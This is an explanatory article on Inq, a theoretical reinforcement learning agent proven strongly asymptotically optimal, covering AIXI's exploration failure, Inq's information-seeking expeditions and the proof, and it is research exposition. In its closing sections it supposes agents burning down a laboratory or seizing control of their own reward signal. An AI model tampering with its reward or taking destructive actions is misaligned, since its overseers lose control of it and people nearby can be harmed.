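# Inq, the inquisitive reinforcement learner of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

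## The problem: learning to act optimally in any computable environment

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is an idealised learning agent, defined mathematically, that no computer could run exactly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter defined it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) and proved that its performance approaches the best possible, with probability 1, in every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. The proof requires that the agent not grow ever more farsighted as it ages. No earlier agent had a guarantee this strong. Inq is called inquisitive because it explores more often when it expects to learn more. They later proved that exploring this thoroughly is dangerous, and Cohen's later agents leave exploration to someone else.

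Inq is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect reward without knowing in advance how the environment works, so it must divide its time between exploiting (doing whatever looks best so far) and exploring (trying something else in case it is better). It must explore enough to find the best course of action, but not so much that it never benefits from finding it.

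### Histories instead of states

Most of the theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process. This means that the agent sees the environment's current state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. If there are finitely many states and the agent can always get back to each of them, it can learn to act optimally by crude methods, such as trying every action in every state many times and keeping track of the results. Even occasional random actions, taken less and less often, provide enough exploration.

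A chatbot can't learn from repeated visits to the same state, because every turn adds to the conversation history and so puts it in a new state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a clearer example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. At each step, the agent outputs "prime" or "composite" and receives a reward of 1 if the word correctly describes the step number, and 0 otherwise. A short program can compute this environment, but it can't be described with a finite set of states.

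The general theory replaces states with the history, the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. The true environment is written μ. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the history. Because a policy takes the whole history as input, a learning agent counts as a single policy, even though its behaviour changes as it learns.

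The theory assumes only that a program can compute μ's probabilities. Leike (2016) argues in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is weak because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not.

### Value and the horizon

An agent that lives forever needs some way to weigh reward now against reward later. A discount function does this by giving step k a weight γₖ, with the weights adding up to a finite total. Write Γₜ for the weight remaining from step t onwards. The value of a policy at step t, given the history so far, is

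V = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₖrₖ over all steps k from t onwards,

where rₖ is the reward at step k. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. It also keeps the question from becoming trivial. The remaining weight shrinks towards 0 as time passes, so without the division every policy's value would go to 0 and all policies would end up "equally good".

The standard choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, at step 1,000,000 just as at step 1. Geometric discounting therefore has a bounded horizon, meaning that for any small fraction δ there is a number of steps m, the same at every age, after which at most a fraction δ of the weight remains (formally, Γₜ₊ₘ/Γₜ ≤ δ for all t). Some discount functions lack a bounded horizon, and Inq's guarantee does not cover agents that use them. For example, if γₖ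 = 1/(k(k+1)), an agent at step t has to look 99t steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight, so it becomes more farsighted as it ages.

### The mixture ξ and AIXI

A Bayesian agent doesn't know μ, so it spreads its belief over every environment it considers possible. It starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each environment ν, and after each step it raises the weights of the environments that predicted well and lowers the rest. Its prediction is the mixture ξ, the average of the environments' predictions under the current weights.

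For Inq the candidates are all computable environments, and the prior is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) / N.

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and N makes the weights sum to 1. Each extra bit of program length cuts the weight by slightly more than half, so simpler environments get more weight, but every environment gets some. The small positive number ε ensures that the prior has finite entropy. Roughly, this means that the agent has only a finite amount to learn about which environment it is in, and the proof of Inq's guarantee relies heavily on this.

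AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, uses such a mixture (usually with ε = 0) and always chooses the action with the highest value under ξ. It therefore maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence measured in this way. AIXI is not computable, since it would have to consider every program.

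AIXI does not end up acting optimally in every computable environment. Seeing why requires a precise definition of "ends up acting optimally".

### Two meanings of eventually optimal

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two definitions based on the gap between the best value any policy could achieve in the environment μ from the present history onwards and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over all the steps so far does so.

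The 2020 paper illustrates the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and action 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, so the best policy always takes action 1 and has a value of 2/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of taking action 1 to approach 1, while weak optimality only requires this of the share of steps on which the agent takes action 1.

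Suppose one agent takes action 1 except at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it takes action 0. It is weakly optimal here, because the exceptions become a vanishing share of its steps. It is not strongly optimal, because with γ = 0.9 its value falls about 0.03 short of the best at each exception, and the exceptions never stop. A second agent takes action 0 at step t with probability 1/t. It is strongly optimal, because action 0 becomes so unlikely at late steps that the gap between its value and the best goes to 0. Yet it takes action 0 more often than the first agent, about seven times on average in the first 1,000 steps against three. A strongly optimal agent can make infinitely many mistakes, as long as the probability of making one at the next step goes to 0.

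Both definitions compare the agent with the best value achievable from its current situation, which may be much less than the best value achievable from the start. If the agent has done something irreversible and every policy now earns 0, the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. This is a weakness, but no agent could always match the best policy from the start. One environment may punish "left" forever and another may punish "right" forever, and no agent can know at the first step which one it is in.

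### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. A worked example from the 2020 paper shows why, using a much smaller set of environments than AIXI's.

There are two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent does not know which, and assigns probability 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible switching step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount is γ = 0.9.

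At step 0, always taking the safe action has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 once, it succeeds with probability 1/4 and then earns 1 forever. If it fails, it loses one step's reward and goes back to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying action 1 therefore has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never yields a reward rises to 102/103. Another try, at any later time, is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. It learns nothing from the safe action, so it makes the same choice at every later step and never tries action 1 again. A failure at any step from 9 onwards has the same effect.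 If action 1 in fact starts yielding 1 at step 200, the agent still collects 1/2 forever when it could be getting 1, and it fails the weak standard as well as the strong one.

Given its beliefs, the agent has made no error, since another try really would lower its expected reward. Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Leike explains that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth about what happens under its own policy, but need not converge for actions it never takes. The prior permanently influences its predictions about those actions.

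How severe this problem is depends on the prior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary policy would bring a reward of 0 forever. As long as that policy yields tolerable reward, AIXI follows it and never learns that the belief is false.

### What randomness buys

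More exploration, the obvious repair, is never enough for a deterministic agent, one whose history always fixes its next action. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of computable environments. Their paper states the result for all policies because it defines a policy as a deterministic function.

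The proof first places an arbitrary candidate in an environment where "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives reward 0. If the candidate is strongly optimal, its value there must approach 1/2. So after some step T, it can never again play "down" for a block of steps long enough to account for a quarter of its remaining discount weight, because its value at the start of such a block would be at most 3/8. With γ = 0.9, the block is only three steps long.

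The second environment is identical up to step T. After that, playing "down" for one whole block unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The candidate never plays a whole block, so it sees the same rewards as in the first environment and behaves the same way, with a value of at most 1/2. A policy that played "down" from now on would have a value of at least 3/4. Because the gap is always at least 1/4, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, can state the sharper result that no deterministic policy is guaranteed to get within ε of the optimum for any ε below 1/4.

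The first stage of the proof fails for a random policy. A deterministic agent that is about to explore is certain to do so, so its value drops by the full loss from exploring. A random agent can begin the block of exploration with a probability that shrinks towards 0, so the expected loss shrinks too. If the probability shrinks slowly enough, the agent still explores infinitely often. A probability of 1/t is slow enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

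Randomness alone isn't enough. An agent that plays "down" with probability 1/t, independently at each step t, completes a three-step block at around step t with a probability of only about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent completes only finitely many blocks. Rare opportunities are also a problem. If something is worth trying only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the same agent tries it on average once in its infinite life. Making the exploration probability fall more slowly helps in this case, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the environment may contain still rarer events. A strongly optimal agent would need some way to tell when there is something to learn.

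### The agents before Inq

In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced a knowledge-seeking agent, which ignores reward and picks the actions it expects to reveal most about which environment it is in. It measures learning by how much its beliefs would change. Because it keeps testing whatever it is unsure of, its predictions become accurate even for actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this ability. But the knowledge-seeking agent does not use what it learns to get reward.

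BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter published in 2014, combines reward maximisation with knowledge-seeking. If the most it could expect to learn over the coming horizon exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to 0, it acts as a knowledge-seeking agent for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it maximises reward under ξ for one step and then checks again. The bursts of exploration become rarer, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon does not grow too fast. It cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least in its usual form, because it is deterministic and the 2011 theorem applies to it.

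Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, does use randomness. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter showed in 2016 that a version of it works in general environments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a whole horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The weight on the true environment does not tend to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns thoroughly what results the best policy gives. If it draws an environment where another policy should do even better, it follows that policy and finds that it doesn't.

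This gives weak optimality, and Leike also proves that the expected gap goes to 0. The gap itself need not go to 0 with probability 1, because each draw commits the agent for a full horizon and bad draws can recur forever, though more and more rarely.

By 2019, there were weakly asymptotically optimal agents for the class of all computable environments, and a proof that no deterministic agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in that class. Nobody knew whether a stochastic agent could be.

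## How Inq explores, and why its performance approaches the optimum

Inq is stochastic, and Cohen and colleagues proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal. At each step it either exploits, taking the action with the highest value under the mixture ξ as AIXI would, or explores. Its chance of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn.

### Measuring what there is to learn

Information gain measures how far new observations move the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the weight on environment ν before the observations and w′(ν) is the weight after them, then

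IG = the sum over all ν of w′(ν) × log(w′(ν)/w(ν)).

This is the KL-divergence from the later beliefs to the earlier ones, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is 0 if the beliefs don't change and positive if they do. An agent that assigns two environments equal probability and then rules one out gains ln 2, or about 0.693. If the evidence only moves the probabilities to 75–25, the agent gains about 0.131.

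Inq uses the knowledge-seeking agent's measure of learning. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, showed that this agent does not treat noise as information. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair learns nothing about its environment from another toss, even though it can't predict the result. Leike contrasts the knowledge-seeking agent with one that random noise can distract because it seeks out unpredictable observations for their own sake.

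Inq has to decide whether to explore before it sees the result, so it uses the expected information gain. A Bayesian agent can predict that its beliefs will change but not in which direction, since it would already have adjusted them if it could. A plan for the next m steps is a rule that determines each action from what has happened since the plan began. Inq calculates a plan's expected gain by averaging the information gain over everything that might happen in those m steps, weighted by ξ's probabilities.

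### Expeditions

An expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, regardless of reward. At every step, Inq works out a new expedition for every length m, with no upper limit. It also keeps earlier expeditions that still have steps left.

So at step t, Inq has an m-step expedition that began k steps ago for every length m and every k smaller than both m and t. It takes the next action of that expedition with probability

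ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected gain }.

Here Inq uses the expected gain it calculated when the expedition began, and η is a positive constant that sets how strongly Inq responds to a chance to learn. The sum of all these ρ is the exploration probability β. With probability 1 − β, Inq takes the reward-maximising action.

The term 1/(m²(m+1)) caps the probability of each expedition of length m, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. At most m expeditions of length m are running at any time, so their total probability is at most 1/(m(m+1)). Over all lengths, these limits add up to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. The caps also make Inq less likely to follow long expeditions than short ones.

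Inq keeps its old expedition plans, with their old probabilities, so that it has some chance of completing every expedition. Cohen and colleagues need this chance because without it, an expedition's expected gain would place no limit on the errors in Inq's beliefs. Suppose a two-step expedition is "wait, then pull the lever". If Inq drew up a new two-step plan at every step, it could keep waiting forever and never pull the lever. The old plan also specifies what to do after departures from it, so Inq can skip a step and still take a later one.

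Inq never commits to an expedition, however. To complete an m-step expedition, it must happen to choose that expedition's action on m separate occasions. This is inefficient. A three-step expedition at its cap has ρ = 1/36, so the draws for that expedition alone complete it about once in 47,000 attempts. But with commitment, Inq's performance would no longer be guaranteed to approach the optimum. If Inq had taken the first step of a three-step expedition and had to take the other two, earning 0 on each instead of 0.6, its value with γ = 0.9 would be 0.114 below the best possible. If this kept happening, even at ever longer intervals, the gap would never converge to 0. BayesExp, which explores for a whole horizon at a time, has this problem. Because Inq draws again at every step, its future exploration is never certain and lowers its value only by the expected loss of reward.

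### An example with a lever

To illustrate the rule with an invented example, suppose an agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0.6, or pull a lever, which gives a reward of 0 but reveals which of two equally likely worlds it is in. The worlds differ only in what the agent sees when it pulls the lever. Let η = 1.

With these beliefs, AIXI would never pull the lever. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so finding out which world is real can't increase them, and each pull reduces its reward by 0.6.

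For Inq, a one-step expedition is to pull the lever, with an expected gain of ln 2. Longer expeditions have the same expected gain, since one pull reveals everything. It makes no difference to the gain when the pull comes or what Inq does on the other steps, so suppose that Inq breaks such ties by pulling every time. The largest cap is 1/2, which is less than ln 2, so every expedition gets exactly its cap. At step 1, no older expeditions exist, and the exploration probability is

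β = 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/36 + 1/80 + … = π²/6 − 1,

or about 0.645. What happens next depends on whether Inq pulls.

| Step | β if Inq pulled at step 1 | β if Inq has not pulled yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.851 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.885 |

If Inq pulled at step 1, new expeditions have nothing left to discover, so their ρ is 0. But the expeditions of two or more steps that began at step 1 are still running, and they keep the probabilities they had at the start. At step 2 these probabilities add up to 0.645 − 1/2, or about 0.145. At step 3 the two-step expedition has also ended, which leaves about 0.062. Inq makes these leftover pulls because it keeps old plans, but on average it makes only about 0.36 of them in its whole life.

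If Inq waited at step 1, the old expeditions are still running and a full set of new ones is added, so β rises to about 0.790. The probability that Inq pulls within the first three steps is about 99%.

Inq therefore gives up reward for knowledge that it can't use. This is deliberate, since in general an agent can't tell in advance which knowledge will be useful. The earlier example, in which a Bayesian agent gave up on action 1 after a failed try at step 100, shows the benefit. If Inq has the same beliefs, again with η = 1, and has not tried action 1 since step 100, then by step 200 a single try has an expected gain of about 0.030. The one-step expedition alone makes Inq try action 1 with that probability, which rises towards 0.055 the longer Inq goes without trying it. If action 1 started giving reward at step 200, Inq should find out within a few dozen steps.

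Inq can also handle rare opportunities, which an agent that explores with probability 1/t can miss forever. If the lever works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, Inq has at least an even chance of pulling it at each of those steps until it succeeds. The probability that it misses all of the first ten opportunities is below 1 in 1,000.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the true environment μ is computable and that the agent has a bounded horizon.

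The idea behind the proof is that a Bayesian agent comes to predict the results of its own policy accurately, and Inq's policy includes every expedition with some probability. As Inq has less and less left to learn from even its most informative plans, it must be predicting the results of all plans well. It can then pick a nearly optimal plan and has little reason to explore. The proof makes this argument precise in five steps.

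### The true environment keeps some weight

Inq could never learn to predict μ if its weight on μ went to 0. Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, misleading observations will not cause this. When μ generates the observations, 1 divided by the current weight on μ does not rise on average from one step to the next. By the martingale convergence theorem, this quantity therefore settles at a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight stays above some positive number forever. That number depends on the history, but the probability that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100.

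This step uses the assumption that μ is computable only to ensure that μ is among Inq's candidates and starts with a positive weight. The argument also works for a smaller class of environments that contains μ.

### There is only a finite amount to learn

Take an m-step expedition that begins now with probability ρ. Because Inq keeps the expedition and its probability, it takes all m actions with probability at least ρᵐ. (The probability may be higher, since other expeditions can call for the same actions.) The rule never sets ρ above η times the expected gain, so the expected gain from completing the expedition is at least ρ/η. Information gain is never negative, so even if Inq learned nothing whenever it failed to complete the expedition, its expected gain over the m steps would be at least

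ρᵐ × ρ/η = ρᵐ⁺¹/η.

Entropy measures how uncertain Inq's beliefs are, and the expected information gain over any period equals the expected fall in entropy. Entropy can't fall below 0, so Inq's expected gain over its whole life is at most Ent(w), the entropy of its prior. The small number ε in the prior keeps this entropy finite. Otherwise there would be no limit on what Inq could expect to learn, and this argument would give no reason for it to stop exploring.

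Now divide Inq's life into consecutive blocks of m steps and add up ρᵐ⁺¹ at the start of each block. The expected total is at most η·Ent(w). There are m ways to place the blocks, and together their starting points cover every step, so the expected total over all steps is at most mη·Ent(w). These expectations use the agent's own mixture ξ. Since ξ includes μ with a starting weight of w(μ), the expectation in the true environment can be at most 1/w(μ) times as large:

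expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over all steps ≤ mη·Ent(w)/w(μ).

In the lever example with m = 1, the bound is 0.693/0.5, or about 1.39, and the actual expected sum is about 0.36. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so its terms must go to 0. So ρ goes to 0 for every m. Cohen and colleagues put the same argument more simply in their 2020 paper, saying that if ρ kept returning to some fixed level, the agent would keep gaining at least a fixed amount of information on average, and the total would be infinite.

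The bound gives little indication of how soon this happens. Each extra bit in the shortest program for μ more than doubles the bound. Long expeditions weaken it further, because it then limits only the sum of a high power of ρ. For nine-step expeditions, the sum of tenth powers stays finite even if ρ shrinks as slowly as 1/t^0.11.

### The total exploration probability goes to 0

Each ρ goes to 0, but β is a sum of infinitely many of them, so without the caps it could stay large. With the caps, expeditions of M steps or more contribute at most 1/M to β at any time. For example, expeditions of 100 steps or more contribute at most 0.01. At most 4,950 shorter expeditions are running at any one step, and each of their probabilities goes to 0, so their sum eventually stays below 0.01 and β stays below 0.02. The same argument works for any positive target, so β goes to 0 with probability 1.

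An agent that explores at a fixed rate can't match this. Kim and Lee analyse a version of Self-AIXI with a fixed exploration rate. Self-AIXI predicts the values of its own actions and picks the action with the highest value. They can show only that this version gets within some distance of the optimum that depends on the exploration rate.

### Accurate predictions about plans Inq never tries

AIXI can remain wrong forever about actions it doesn't take. To show that Inq can't, the proof uses an identity from Orseau and colleagues' 2013 paper. A plan's expected information gain equals the weighted average, over all candidate environments, of the KL-divergence between each environment's predictions and those of ξ when the agent follows the plan. So a plan is informative exactly when the candidates predict different results for it.

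The true environment is one of the candidates. Its share of the average can't exceed the whole, so

difference between μ and ξ under a plan ≤ expected gain of the plan / weight on μ.

The squared error in the probability that ξ gives to any m-step outcome is at most this difference. Inq chooses the m-step expedition to maximise expected gain, so no other m-step plan has a higher expected gain. The expedition's ρ goes to 0 while its cap stays fixed, so its expected gain must also go to 0. By the first step of the proof, the weight on μ stays above a fixed positive number. The error therefore goes to 0 for every m-step plan at once.

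Suppose the weight on μ never falls below 0.01 and the best m-step expedition has an expected information gain of one millionth. Then for any m-step plan, ξ gives each possible outcome a probability within 0.01 of the true one. Inq reaches this accuracy once even the most informative plan would teach it almost nothing, so it doesn't have to try every plan.

Inq may never find out which environment it is in, because several candidates can make the same predictions about all future observations, whatever the agent does. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that expected information gain can go to 0 while the agent's beliefs still have some entropy.

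### From accurate predictions to near-optimal value

The last step of the argument shows that good predictions lead to good performance, and it is the only step that uses the bounded horizon. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 time steps always carry 99% of the discount weight, so Inq only needs accurate predictions for 44-step plans, which it eventually has.

Counting only the next 44 steps of rewards lowers the value of the best policy for μ by at most 0.01. Once Inq's predictions are accurate enough, calculating those expected rewards with ξ instead of μ changes the result by at most another 0.01. Inq's exploiting policy is the best one under ξ, so under ξ it does at least as well as the best policy for μ. Counting only 44 steps of its rewards lowers its value by at most 0.01, and switching back from ξ to μ changes the result by at most another 0.01. Inq's exploiting policy therefore has a value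 within 0.04 of the best possible in the true environment.

Inq doesn't always follow that policy, because it sometimes explores. But β goes to 0, so eventually it stays below, say, 0.0001. From then on, Inq exploits for 44 steps in a row with probability at least 0.9999⁴⁴, or about 0.9956. Exploration therefore adds less than 0.005 to the gap, and the whole gap is below 0.045.

The same calculation works with any smaller allowance in place of 0.01. A smaller allowance requires predictions over more steps and a lower β, so Inq takes longer to meet these requirements. But for any given allowance, the number of steps stays the same as Inq ages, so Inq meets them with probability 1, and the gap goes to 0.

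## What the guarantee leaves out, and why such exploration is dangerous

Inq's guarantee does not specify a time step by which the agent will perform well, and Leike argues that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose two actions give the same reward until step N. From then on, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and nothing before step N indicates which. Either action could be the better one, so there are two such environments, and in at least one of them the agent picks the wrong action at step N with probability at least 1/2. With γ = 0.9, this puts its value at least 0.05 below the best possible. N can be arbitrarily large, so no agent is sure to be within 0.05 of the optimum in every computable environment by any fixed step. A bound that depended on the environment's complexity would be little help, since a very short program can specify an enormous N.

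The standard also counts an agent as optimal once it has ruined itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that this is true even if it does so on the first step. Lattimore and Hutter thought this problem was unavoidable for learning in environments with traps, which are situations the agent cannot escape whatever it does. They pointed out that popular algorithms for finite Markov decision processes have the same problem.

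A cleverer design could not make such an agent computable either. For deterministic agents, Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program is about to choose. The agent gets 0 forever, while a policy that always chose a different action would get 1 at every step. If the agent is computable, so is this environment. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends the result to random agents. With two actions, for example, the environment can calculate the agent's probabilities and reward only the less likely action, so the agent's expected reward is at most about 1/2 per step. The argument does not apply to Inq because an environment that had to run Inq would be uncomputable, and so would not belong to the class. For a small enough class of environments, such as a finite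 one, Inq is computable.

### Agents that grow more farsighted

Inq's proof fails if the agent's horizon grows without limit. The proof shows that for any fixed k, Inq's predictions about the next k steps become accurate. It doesn't follow that they become accurate when k grows over time, as it does for an increasingly farsighted agent. Suppose, for illustration, that at step t the error in k-step predictions is k/(k + t). For any fixed k, the error goes to 0. But an agent with the discount function γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) has to look 99t steps ahead, and for k = 99t the error is always 0.99.

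Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the question still appears to be open. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal with the discount function above, because the agent would have to keep exploring for stretches as long as its life so far, which would spoil a fixed share of its average performance.

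Leike stresses that this proof does not cover random policies. His own theorem that the expected gap goes to 0 under Thompson sampling needs no condition on the horizon. So if strong optimality is impossible here, the reason must be the difference between an expected gap that goes to 0 and a gap that goes to 0 with probability 1. A 2026 result by Kim and Lee covers non-geometric discount functions, but it doesn't help with this question because it requires the weights to shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every late step, which keeps the horizon bounded.

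### The grid-world test

In the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids. One cell of each grid held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered that cell. The agents planned only six steps ahead, which limited Inq's expeditions to six steps, and they estimated the value of plans from 600 sampled futures. The experimenters set η to 1 and γ to 0.99, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

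On 10×10 grids, all three agents performed about equally well. On 20×20 grids, Inq again matched BayesExp but did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because a Thompson agent moves at random when it draws a world whose dispenser is more than six steps away, since no plan it considers earns anything. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to head for cells they haven't visited. From a corner, six moves can reach at most 28 cells, which is 28% of the small grid but 7% of the large one, so a Thompson agent has this problem more often on the large grid.

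This is modest evidence that Inq's way of exploring still works in small worlds when it is crudely approximated. But BayesExp, which has only a weak guarantee, did just as well, and no finite run could reveal the difference between the two guarantees. The grids also had no traps, so a wrong move could only delay the agent.

### Exploring at a constant rate

Kim and Lee proposed AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that explores much more simply. It is model-free, meaning that it predicts directly from the history how much discounted reward will follow each action, without trying to work out how its environment behaves. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

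Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above 0, AIQI with suitable settings eventually comes within ε of the optimum with probability 1. If ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem holds for an agent that makes one random choice in a thousand steps on average (τ = 0.001) and predicts its rewards over the next 66 steps. AIQI was the first model-free agent with a guarantee of this kind, and most practical reinforcement learning is model-free.

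In exchange, AIQI only gets within ε of the optimum. It never stops making random choices, and getting closer requires a different agent with a smaller τ. It is also worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's experience, because it learns how well an action turned out given what the other agent did next. If a plan yields high reward only when completed, and the agent AIQI observes usually starts the plan but fails to complete it, AIQI will conclude that starting the plan is a mistake.

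AIQI also needs a "grain of truth" assumption that is harder to satisfy than Inq's. Inq only has to give some weight to the true environment, whereas AIQI has to give some to the true relation between its actions and its later rewards. That relation depends on how AIQI will act, which depends on its predictions. So its set of candidate predictors must include one that correctly describes an agent using that same set. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

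Letting τ fall to 0 would not close the remaining gap. However slowly a computable exploration rate falls to 0, some computable environment offers opportunities so rarely that the agent explores, on average, at fewer than one of them over its infinite lifetime.

Exploring at a constant rate avoids this problem but is dangerous. If some sequence of three actions would always destroy the agent, an agent that keeps acting at random will eventually take it. Inq faces the same danger in the long run, even though it explores less and less.

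### Why an optimal agent must try everything

Leike observed in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps, because they might contain treasure. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues made this precise in their 2020 paper.

Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. They call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if it earns 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth, its value never exceeds 0.941 when γ = 0.9.

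From this they prove the Try Everything lemma. It covers any plan of finite length that a program could carry out, and any kind of situation that a program could recognise and that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the whole plan from that kind of situation infinitely many times.

Suppose the plan is to press a red button, and the agent presses it seven times and then never again. Suppose also that a second environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth press, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can compute this environment, so a strongly optimal agent has to do well in it too. But the agent never makes the eighth press, so it has the same experiences and the same value in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, this value stays some distance below 1, while pressing the button once more in the second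 environment would have a value of 1. The difference never shrinks to zero, so the agent was not strongly optimal.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the plan is to press the red button and then a blue one, the argument above shows that the agent must press red infinitely often. Suppose it completes the pair only seven times. In some computable environment, the eighth completion brings a reward of 1 forever, and the agent is one step from that reward whenever it has just pressed red. A strongly optimal agent can't keep passing up that reward. Because the hypothetical reward is only one step away at those moments, discounting doesn't weaken the argument, and the lemma covers plans far longer than the agent's horizon.

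### Destroyed or incapacitated

An agent that tries everything will be destroyed if anything it can try would destroy it. To state this exactly, Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring from which a computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is less than 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

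The same conclusion holds for events other than destruction, such as the agent burning down the laboratory. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for any definition. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They even suggest defining it by whether a particular human, after reading the history, says the agent seems to have been destroyed.

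Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. The word suits a person or an autopilot, which would have to lose a great deal of ordinary ability before self-destruction became impossible. They mention that mental hospitals have to worry even about pens, which patients could use to harm themselves. The word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

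They concede that, on some definitions of destruction, it could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons without the agent being truly incapacitated. For example, an agent whose defences kept improving, so that every plan's chance of destroying it shrank towards 0, would technically count as incapacitated. This exception is narrow because the definition includes deliberate plans as well as accidents. Destruction would remain accessible if the agent could still switch off its own defences and then destroy itself.

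For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means that the opportunities make up more than a vanishing share of all steps. A weakly optimal agent that has a chance to destroy itself at every tenth step will eventually do so. If the chance comes only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent may ignore it forever, because mistakes on so few steps don't affect its long-run average.

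### Ways out of the theorem

Someone who controls the agent's rewards could make the No Heaven assumption false by giving the agent near-maximal reward forever and designing it to recognise that this will continue. The agent could then stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues answer that this would effectively freeze the agent's policy. The agent could also make the assumption false by seizing control of its own reward signal, but that is not a reassuring solution.

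The assumption makes no difference for the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review. They report that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq satisfy the Try Everything lemma even if there is an accessible heaven. For Inq, this is probably because its exploration rule doesn't include reward. Even if it earned 1 at every step, it would still go on expeditions as long as it had something to learn. AIQI also tries everything, because it always gives every action at least a small fixed probability.

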